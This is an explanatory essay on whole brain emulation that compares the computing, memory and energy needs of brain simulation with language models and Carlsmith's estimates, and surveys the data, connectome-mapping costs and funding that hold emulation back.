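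In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected no reduction in computing from updating a neuron only when a spike arrives. They calculated that with 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second, a neuron receives 10,000 spikes a second, so updating it at every arrival is about as much work as updating it every tenth of a millisecond. This is compatible with the 2025 estimates, because much of their apparent reduction comes from comparison with a more wasteful step-by-step simulation, which updates every synapse at every step. The 2008 step-by-step simulation already did work at a synapse only when a spike passed through it.

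Once idle synapses need almost no computing, neurons account for about 95% of the operations, so the choice of neuron model matters a great deal. If leaky integrate-and-fire neurons were good enough, they would need at most about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the total would drop to around 2 × 10^16. That is about 700 times less than the 1.4 × 10^19 the calculation started with. How much computing an emulation uses therefore depends on the programmer's methods as well as on biology.

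Memory doesn't shrink in the same way, because the computer still has to store the state of idle synapses. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the extra records needed for long-term learning could roughly double that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the state at 3 to 5 petabytes and the number of H100s at 10,000 to 40,000. Those two ranges don't quite match, because an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them.

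The lower chip counts also assume that one can delete most of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. That would cut the state to about 1 petabyte, which would fit on 12,500 chips. Nobody has shown that this works in a detailed brain model, and it seems a bold assumption for a copy meant to be a particular person. Newer chips are a more reliable way to reduce the number needed. They hold 288 gigabytes each, so between 10,000 and 18,000 of them could hold the full 3 to 5 petabytes.

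At $2 per chip per hour, renting 40,000 H100s would cost $80,000 for each hour of the copy's time. A company could afford this for a demonstration, but hardly for ordinary office work.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. The table compares some of the larger or more detailed simulations. The figures for the runs up to 2007 come from Sandberg and Bostrom, and those for the last two come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

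| Simulation | Size | Hardware | Level of detail | Slower than real time by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a cerebellum, 2000 | 16 Purkinje cells, 244,000 granule cells | 128-processor Cray | 4,500 compartments per Purkinje cell | 4,500 times |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 synapses | 27 processors | Wiring regenerated instead of stored | 4.3 million times |
| Patch of cortex, 2006 | 22 million neurons, 11 billion synapses | IBM Blue Gene | 6-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 5,900 times |
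| Network with learning, 2007 | 8 million neurons, about 50 billion synapses | 4,096-processor Blue Gene | Izhikevich neurons with a learning rule | 10 times |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons | 578 times |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | 14,012 GPUs | Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons | 65 to 119 times |

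The slowdowns are a poor guide to what hardware could do. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that researchers usually choose the largest model that fits their computer and then simulate as many seconds as they are willing to wait for. A smaller model on the same machine would run faster, at least until communication between processors limited its speed.

Izhikevich's simulation is still the largest by number of synapses, but that number can be a poor guide to what an emulation would need. Simulating one second took 50 days on 27 processors. They could not have stored 10^15 synapses, so the program regenerated each neuron's connections whenever it needed them. This works for random wiring, because the same formula always produces the same connections. A real person's wiring follows no such formula, so an emulation would have to get it from a scan and store it.

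In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues did store the synapses in their simulation. Their GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which left less than five bytes for each synapse, a third of what the example above assumes. To reduce the traffic between GPUs, they let those within a group communicate directly and passed messages between groups through a single bridge, as Wang and Aimone describe. Each GPU also calculated while sending and receiving data. Wang and Aimone were impressed by the resulting speed and took the run as a sign that today's largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse in a human brain.

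Researchers are also making progress on more detailed simulations of smaller brains. *Brain simulation*, an article from the biotechnology news outlet GEN, reports that in 2025 a team used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, to simulate the cortex of a mouse down to the activity of its synapses. One of the researchers, Yamazaki, called it "a technical feat, but it's only the first step". His colleague Arkhipov said they hoped to move on to the whole mouse brain and eventually to human models.

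### A brain-sized simulation is not a copy of a brain

Lu and colleagues matched the number of neurons in a human brain, but they had no connectome. They worked from brain scans divided into cubes 3 millimetres across, averaging about two million neurons each. The scans indicated how dense the neurons were in each cube and how likely two cubes were to be connected. They filled in all finer detail with statistical guesses. The neurons were all of the same simplified type, with about 1,000 incoming synapses each in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum.

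They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a scan of a person looking at pictures. The correlation exceeded 0.98 in the brain regions that received the input and was 0.75 across the cortex as a whole. They also trained the model to predict how participants would rate the emotional content of pictures, and its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655. Wang and Aimone consider the run the first at this scale to combine measured biological constraints with a mental task. But the scanner averages over millions of neurons, and very different wiring could produce the same averages, so the match doesn't show whether any individual neuron is behaving correctly.

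With guessed wiring and uniform neurons, the model falls short even of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation. The run shows that a computer can update that many neurons and synapses and move spikes between them at a tolerable speed. Whether the result thinks like a person, or thinks at all, is a separate question that adding more chips won't answer.

Adding the missing features will also require more computing. Wang and Aimone expect future work to keep the brain the same size but make it more complex, with branching neurons, synapses that respond partly at random, and learning. They cannot say how much more computing this will take, but they think that branches and learning may eventually make neurons require more computing than synapses. The added complexity would also reduce the uniformity that makes GPUs efficient.

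Testing whether a model learns as a person does also takes a long time, because plasticity works over seconds, days and months. At the speeds Lu and colleagues reached, simulating one year of experience would take 65 to 119 years.

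## Can the same abilities be had for less computing without copying the brain?

An emulation has to compute everything in its model of the brain, whether or not the task depends on it. A laptop, for example, can add two numbers directly, in one operation. It could also get the same answer by simulating the chip of a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and reading the simulated display. If the chip has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 steps to produce the answer, even one operation per transistor per step adds up to five million operations.

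In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) uses a similar comparison to argue that simulating neurons takes more computing than is needed to achieve what neurons do. He also gives an example from old video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could already play its games using emulators that took shortcuts, though these needed patches for particular games and sometimes got pixels wrong. According to a 2011 article, a programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful emulator run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC. Simulating every transistor was slower still, and the fastest computers of 2011 could not run even Pong, a game from 1972, at full speed that way.

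The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the same distinction for the brain in 2005. He estimated that emulating it would take about 10^19 calculations per second, but that 10^16 would be enough to do what all its regions do, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022).

The calculator example makes the shortcut look easier to find than it is, because everyone already knows that the chip adds. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and change any part of it, the methods revealed only interesting structure in the data, not how the chip processed information. Neuroscientists have much poorer access to the brain, so they may be far from knowing what to compute instead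 of copying it. Engineers can avoid this problem only if training finds a program they could not have written themselves.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can.

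He gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals. An event inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out or summarise the rest. For signals at synapses, the sum is

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

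Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith chose a much lower rate, mainly because spikes use energy. One study he relied on estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, and found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The low figure of one operation per spike assumes that a spike only raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can calculate this change with one addition. The high figure of 100 allows for complications such as the rise and fade of the current, which one researcher estimated would take 40 operations to model.

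A neuron model must also compute when the neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, which again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, with each neuron treated as a single point. He expected many computational neuroscientists to consider this more than the tasks require.

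Learning adds to the computing needed, but perhaps not by much. When training an artificial network, the computer usually runs the network forwards to get an answer and then works backwards to adjust the connections, and the two passes take roughly equal amounts of computing. Several of the experts thought that learning in the brain would take about as much computing as the brain's other signalling, which would double the total. Carlsmith thought that glia, electrical synapses and other forms of signalling probably wouldn't add a comparable amount, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than ordinary spikes, though he was unsure about some of them.

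The table gives the results of his other methods, taken from his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, from the visual cortex | A program that classifies images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional, from the retina | An estimate for detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
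| Functional, from the retina | Neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the physics of erasing information | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves signals around | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The functional method takes a program that does the job of some part of the brain and scales up its computing to the whole brain. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2, for example, uses about 10^9 operations per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate relies on assumptions he called "very made-up". He assumed that a classifier as good as a human would need 100 times as much computing, and that the brain does this work with 1% of its visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all its neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10^15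 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

For the limit method, he used Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations per second. This isn't a strict limit on what the tasks require, since the brain need not use anything like ordinary computer arithmetic.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. Both estimates assume the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

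### A budget for performance

Carlsmith compared his project to planning a bridge. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough for a similar one, but a better design might need fewer. In the same way, 10^15 FLOP/s might be enough even if less would also work.

Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to produce the right outputs from the right inputs. One of his examples is reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, as well as an average reviewer would. A system could do this without having anyone's childhood memories or working internally as a brain does. Carlsmith also left out consciousness and personal identity. An emulation of a particular person would have to reproduce much more than her ability to review papers.

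Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's performance, about 10^15 FLOP/s, is about 14,000 times lower than the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s needed for the emulation described earlier, partly because he counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. An emulation that does the same needs about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 320 times his figure. With the simplest point neurons, it needs around 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is only 20 times his figure and well inside his range.

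We can't use the mechanistic method to determine whether engineered AI would need less computing than a lean emulation, because the method estimates what a lean model of the brain would need. It does suggest that the tasks require far less biological detail than some emulations would include. Evidence that other designs need less computing has to come from those designs.

### What has happened to the estimate since

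Later papers have not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, give or take a factor of ten, and says there is "no canonical answer" to how much computation a brain does. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes Carlsmith's methods as converging on 10^15 to 10^21, which makes his conclusion sound more pessimistic than it was. He found 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thought the tasks were unlikely to require more than 10^21.

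*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher figures, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s by one method and 6.24 × 10^18 by another. The first range matches 86 billion neurons, each using 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Neurons can't fire faster than that because they need a brief pause after each spike. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14, so the estimate is higher almost entirely because of the firing rate.

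Byrnes argues for a lower figure than Carlsmith. He considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, partly because people who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them efficiently for a computer instead of simulating the neurons that run them. He suggests this might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for the number. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC from early 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming people had already found the algorithm and spent a few years improving it. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

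Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, disagreed in a comment on Byrnes's post. The card reaches its top speed only on dense tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. He calculated that running them on such hardware would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, and that reading the synapses from memory quickly enough would take about 100 cards. Byrnes had argued that a person's knowledge would fit into far less memory than the number of synapses suggests. He first guessed 10 gigabytes, then 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Cannell replied that compressed knowledge takes less memory but more computing to use. If he is right, an AI that doesn't copy the brain's wiring may still need much of the computing that the wiring does.

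### What a language model uses

Engineered AI already needs very little computing for some narrow tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Byrnes quotes, noted in 2018 that a computer can play chess much better than any human with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes estimated that such a program needs fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. But a chess program does nothing else, and strong AI would have to do everything that humans do, so much of this advantage could disappear as the list of tasks grows.

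Language models are a better comparison because they do many kinds of intellectual work. They produce text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and many recent models use only some of them, the active parameters, for each token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Mistral Large 4, an October 2026 model from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. If it produces 50 tokens a second, it uses about

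2 × 49 billion × 50 ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is 1/200 of Carlsmith's 10^15 and about 1/4,000 of what the least demanding emulation would need. The emulation that updates every synapse at every step would need nearly three million times as much.

Mistral Large 4 does not match human abilities, so this calculation doesn't show that those abilities can run on 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It also leaves out some of the computing needed to relate each token to earlier text, and any lasting learning while the model runs. Updating every parameter after each token would roughly double or triple the figure.

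The sizes of the strongest models are not public, and they may use much more computing. Even so, a model producing 50 tokens a second would need 10 trillion active parameters to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, and 200 trillion to reach the least demanding emulation. To use 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, it would need 140 quadrillion, which would occupy about 200,000 H100 chips for a single conversation. No company could serve millions of customers that way, so the strongest models must use far less computing than a detailed emulation.

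Language models may have no such advantage over the brain itself. Byrnes estimated that the brain's language areas perform about 3 × 10^12 operations in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3 needs for a comparable step. Cannell redid the calculation with more operations for GPT-3 and a wider range for the brain, and found them about equal. Both calculations treat one step of GPT-3 as something like a thought, which is a loose analogy, but they give no reason to think the brain is thousands of times more wasteful than a language model.

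### Twenty watts

The brain uses about 20 watts. An H100 can draw about 700, so the 209,000 chips in the most wasteful version of the emulation would draw about 146 megawatts, more than seven million times as much. The simulation wastes energy because a computer has to calculate each change in a neuron's voltage and keep moving the numbers between memory and processor. In a living neuron, charge leaks across the membrane and signals from different synapses combine in the cell's voltage without any arithmetic. Similarly, a small solar cell can power a pocket calculator but not a laptop simulating the calculator's transistors.

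Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* separates efficiency into energy per operation, physical size, speed, the number of steps a basic task takes, and the amount of data needed for learning. An AI can use fewer operations than an emulation and still use more energy than a brain.

For most uses of AI, energy matters less than one might expect. Byrnes calculated that a machine drawing 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same price, the emulation drawing 146 megawatts would use about $14,600 an hour. Other hardware could narrow this gap. Neuromorphic chips, like the brain, keep memory close to the circuits that compute, so they use much less energy to move data. How much computing an emulation wastes therefore depends partly on the kind of chip that runs it.

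### Training costs

Before anyone can use an engineered AI, somebody has to train it. An emulation would skip this stage, because it would start with whatever the scanned person had already learned. (Fitting the emulation to her brain would also take computing, and it would need the right data. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings of a brain's activity are often not enough to settle a model's parameters.)

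Training a system can take far more computing than using it once. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations per image but took about 10^19 to train, enough to classify a billion images. Large language models take much more computing to train. As of September 2025, the largest published training estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 9.5 × 10^23 operations in thirty years, so the training run used about 500 times as many.

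The same amount of computing would run one emulation at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for only about fourteen months. An emulation that needed only 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s could run for nearly 50 years, and one that needed 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s could run for about 800. If somebody wanted only one strong AI and already had a working emulation, running the emulation for a whole career could take less computing than training a new system.

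But a company has to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. A million emulations at 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s each would use 5 × 10^26 operations in about 26 minutes. Companies that expect to run AI on that scale have good reason to use a huge amount of computing for training if each copy then needs less to run. This assumes the trained system would be as capable as an emulation, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to train one that is.

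### Learning from less data

Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as having the engineer work for a year. He cites an estimate that the equivalent ratio for AI might be several hundred million, and says he has no great explanation for the difference.

Part of the explanation may be a tradeoff between network size and the amount of training data. A larger network can learn as much from fewer examples, though it uses more computing on each. Cannell points out that AI companies have plenty of text but limited memory on their chips, so they train relatively small networks on enormous amounts of data. The brain has to learn within one lifetime, but it has many synapses to learn with. He estimated that the brain's language areas perform 10^21 to 10^22 operations while learning, compared with 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3. By his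 figures, GPT-3 also learned from almost 1,000 times as much language.

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much text. This comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because people also learn from seeing, touching and trying things, and evolution shaped their brains before they heard a first word. Still, no company could train a model like GPT-3 on 220 million words and expect it to write as well as an adult.

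Where data is plentiful, a company can make up for inefficient learning by buying more computing. More computing doesn't help with a new job that has only a handful of examples. An emulation that reproduced the brain's plasticity would learn such a job as quickly as the person it copied, even if nobody understood how. Engineers who didn't copy the brain would have to find a method that learns equally well from so few examples.

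The efficiency claim in the argument about motives is therefore sound for running AI in large numbers on today's chips. Even the least demanding emulation would use thousands of times as much computing as Mistral Large 4, a language model that already does much useful intellectual work. An engineered system with all the abilities of a human might need much more computing than today's models, but it could use a thousand times as much as Mistral Large 4 and still use less than that emulation. The claim is much weaker for a single system whose savings in running must make up for the computing used to train it, or for work that has to be learned from very little data.

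## What else holds brain emulation back, and could it still overtake engineered AI?

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could run an emulation of a human brain, because nobody has the data to build one. In the summary of their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues name experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They write that even for the roundworm and the fruit fly, the available data is "scarce and incomplete". Experts also told the team that laboratories have made less than 5% of existing data public.

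This weakens the link between computing and the direction of research in the argument about motives. The computing an emulation wastes would limit how many copies people could afford to run, but it doesn't explain why nobody has built the first one. The argument can still support the conclusion that most strong AI will be engineered if it includes the cost of data, but it then depends on the prices of microscopes and skilled labour, which can change independently of the price of chips.

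Engineered AI also needs a great deal of data, but people had already written most of the text for other reasons, and companies could copy it cheaply. Brain emulation needs maps of synapses, which researchers have to make specially because people's everyday activities don't produce them.

### From a brain to a wiring diagram

To make a connectome, researchers have to destroy the brain. They preserve it with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so the software can easily lose one or join it to the wrong cell.

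The main alternative to electron microscopy is expansion microscopy. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls it apart evenly, until the synapses are visible under a light microscope. They can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show.

Imaging a large brain takes a very long time by either method. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, cites a 2023 report on mapping a mouse brain by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Twenty electron microscopes would need about five years, and the imaging would cost $200–300 million. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so at the same speed 27,000 microscopes would need a decade to image it.

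Expansion microscopy is not yet faster at the resolution a connectome needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a team that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 300 years for a whole mouse brain and nearly 900,000 for a human one. Another system imaged a whole mouse brain in a day, though too coarsely to trace every neuron. That system costs at most $250,000, so a large project could buy thousands if engineers could make it sharp enough.

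Correcting the software's mistakes, which researchers call proofreading, used to cost far more than imaging. The Wellcome Trust put it at $7–21 billion for a mouse brain. In the fruit fly, tracing a neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work in 2018, but better software later cut this to 19 minutes. Human tissue is harder to proofread. When a team imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the first release contained only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

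Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He cites expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take 6.7 million hours. If those are hours of human work, $100 million would cover less than $15 an hour, with nothing left for imaging, so he must be assuming that barcodes or better software will eliminate most of that work.

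The cost per neuron of mapping a connectome, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues use budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. They project a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

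That projection looks optimistic. The cost per neuron took nearly forty years to fall from $16,500 to $100, and it would have to fall another hundredfold in about five. A price per neuron also doesn't carry over well from fish to people. A larval zebrafish has about 800 cubic micrometres of brain tissue per neuron, a mouse about 6,400 and a human about 14,000. If processing a given volume cost the same, each human neuron would cost 17 times as much as a fish neuron.

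Storing the images is also a problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion terabytes. Compression can reduce this by up to 128 times, which still leaves around 16 million terabytes.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

An electron microscope shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but little about which chemical it releases or which receptors the receiving cell has. These determine whether a spike excites or inhibits the next cell, and how strongly, so modellers have to make assumptions about them.

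In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the survey, and his colleagues turned the fly's connectome into a running model of more than 127,000 neurons. They classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on predictions of the chemical it releases, and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. If neuron A has 30 synapses onto B and 10 onto C, a spike in A affects B's voltage three times as much as C's. They used a single number for the whole brain to convert synapse counts into changes in voltage, and adjusted it until a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube responded properly to sugar.

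The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, which is surprisingly good for such crude assumptions, so wiring evidently determines a good deal. But the team mostly tested feeding and antennal grooming, which are simple, well-studied reactions, and the model's neurons stay silent until they receive input, unlike a living fly's.

Results from the worm are less encouraging. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light (optogenetics) and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because some chemicals spread outside the synapses.

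Recordings from the living brain could supply what the wiring diagram lacks, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. In a mouse's brain, light scatters so much that microscopes can pick out individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million of its neurons. They hope instead to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then infer the function of mammalian neurons from their structure. Nobody knows whether rules learned from small animals such as fish will hold for the human cortex.

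Even a complete recording of neural activity might not be enough, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. They can do this with light in flies and worms, but this technique, called optogenetics, isn't currently an option in living people, for ethical and technical reasons.

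A study by Simeon and colleagues suggests how much data a model may need if it learns from recordings alone. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. Each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. Predicting 180 steps ahead, nine times as far, would take about five doublings, or recordings from some 8,400 worms. A model that also used the worm's wiring might need fewer, but the worm has only 300 neurons, and 180 steps last only about two minutes.

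### Why most models cannot learn

Even with a perfect scan and the right synaptic strengths, most of today's brain models could not learn, because they run with fixed synapses.

Modellers would include learning if they knew its rules. To find out how a synapse changes, they would need to measure its strength before and after an experience and record the signals that reached it in between. Electron microscopy gives only one picture of each synapse, because the brain must be dead and sliced. Recordings from living animals cover at most about a hundredth of a lifetime. They also miss most of the neuromodulators that affect learning, because researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 of these chemicals and a mouse brain contains hundreds.

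Some learning rules are simple, such as the one based on which of two cells fires first. But a learning rule has to be more accurate than a rule for firing, because its errors accumulate. If a model makes a synapse another 1% too strong every day, the synapse will be about 38 times too strong after a year. Real synapses have limits that prevent this, and the modeller would have to reproduce those accurately too.

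Language models also run with fixed parameters, but people still find them useful because they can refer back to the conversation and to any documents they have been given. A frozen emulation might manage with written notes, like a person with amnesia, but it would never get better at a job through practice. An emulation's best advantage over engineered AI would be its ability to learn new work from very few examples, and that ability depends on the part of the brain's workings that modellers understand least.

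### From worm to human

The table shows how far researchers had got with each animal by 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete | About 150 | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | More than 70,000 | Holding position in a current |
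| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming reactions |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 mm³ of 450 | About 1 million | Responses of a small part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of 1.2 million | About 100 with one probe | Brain-sized networks with guessed wiring |

Research on the worm gives reason not to expect much from a connectome alone. Biologists have had the worm's wiring since 1986, but the best model of it, from 2024, includes 136 of its 300 neurons and simulates one kind of movement. Worms also differ from one another more than researchers once thought. As many as 40 to 50% of the connections can vary between animals of the same age and sex, so a model that combines data from many worms does not copy any one of them.

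Researchers have mapped the fly's wiring and built several lifelike simulated bodies, but they have only begun to connect the two. NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 65 segments, can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. Its developers used a model of the fly's visual system, based on real wiring, to make it follow another fly, but fairly simple controllers still move its legs. In another project, an artificial neural network learned to control a virtual fly's walking and flight by imitating real flies. A video of a simulated fly walking is therefore weak evidence of emulation unless the copied brain is controlling the legs.

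The zebrafish may soon provide the best test of whether a model built from a brain's wiring can predict its activity. Researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, then imaged the same animal's brain to map its wiring. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists expected full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly in three to eight years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a project on an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

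Some human brain projects have a different aim. Stanford University announced one, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, in November 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Over five years, the project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. One of its methods tracks blood flow and oxygen levels, and another, magnetoencephalography, measures magnetic fields outside the head. Neither shows which neurons connect to which. The resulting "digital twin" might predict brain activity very well, but it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, much like the language model trained on a diary.

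### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. They put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience over the past twenty years at about $0.5 billion a year, spread over many small academic grants. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Most of that money goes on chips and data centres, so comparing the totals overstates the difference in research effort, but even a hundredth of the AI spending would be several times the neuroscience budget.

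Companies can sell engineered AI long before it matches a human. A translation program can save its users money even when it is only tolerable, and it saves them more as it improves. The income pays for the next model, and investors can see what each improvement earns. Brain emulation has no comparable series of products. A company that had reproduced 60% of an accountant's brain would not have a product that could do 60% of the accountant's work, and the partial emulation quite possibly wouldn't work at all.

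Partial results may still find some buyers. A drug company, for instance, might use a good model of part of the brain to choose which compounds to test. But such buyers are fewer and poorer than those of office software, so the work depends on grants and donors. In 2025, a change in priorities at the US National Institutes of Health apparently disrupted a $33 million Harvard-led project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. The researchers seem to have carried on without the agency's support.

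The shortage of money could end quickly. An emulated fly would cost less than a thousandth of what companies invest in AI in a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that a successful mouse emulation would probably bring massive investment in a human one. The companies now building data centres could afford even $100 billion for a human connectome. That money would pay for microscopes and proofreading, but researchers could use it to discover the rules of plasticity only if they knew which experiments to do.

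### Could emulation still come first?

Schons used to find the idea of emulating a human brain absurd. In his essay for Asimov Press, he now calls it plausible that his readers will live to see one running, "not in the next few years, but likely in the next few decades". The Allen Institute also expects it to take a few decades, but its estimate is hardly independent, because one of the survey's authors works there. Both estimates come from people who want the field to grow, and Markram's promise of a human brain by 2019 is a reason to treat them with care. If they are right, engineered AI would have to fall short of strong AI for decades more for emulation to come first.

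Brain emulation could still overtake engineered AI if engineers ran out of useful data or found that their methods couldn't reproduce some human abilities. Governments might also ban engineered AI as dangerous but allow work on emulation to continue. But the ban would have to last until emulation succeeded, and companies and rival governments would have strong reasons to break it.

Advanced AI might speed up emulation. AI has already sped up proofreading, and better programs could design experiments or work out a neuron's behaviour from its proteins. Other steps would remain slow. Chemicals take time to soak through tissue, somebody has to build the microscopes, and testing what a mouse remembers after three months takes three months. Careful researchers would also want to emulate a mouse successfully before they scanned a person. If they discovered after the human scan that they had failed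 to label an important protein, they couldn't go back and label it, because the brain would have been destroyed.

A simpler problem with relying on AI is that a system able to do all the intellectual work of creating an emulation would already be strong AI, or close to it, so the emulation would come second. Emulation could come first only with help from narrower programs, such as PATHFINDER, which trace neurons or analyse recordings very well but can't do most other jobs. But the companies best able to make these tools are also working on general systems, and they can use their advances there without waiting for a brain scan.

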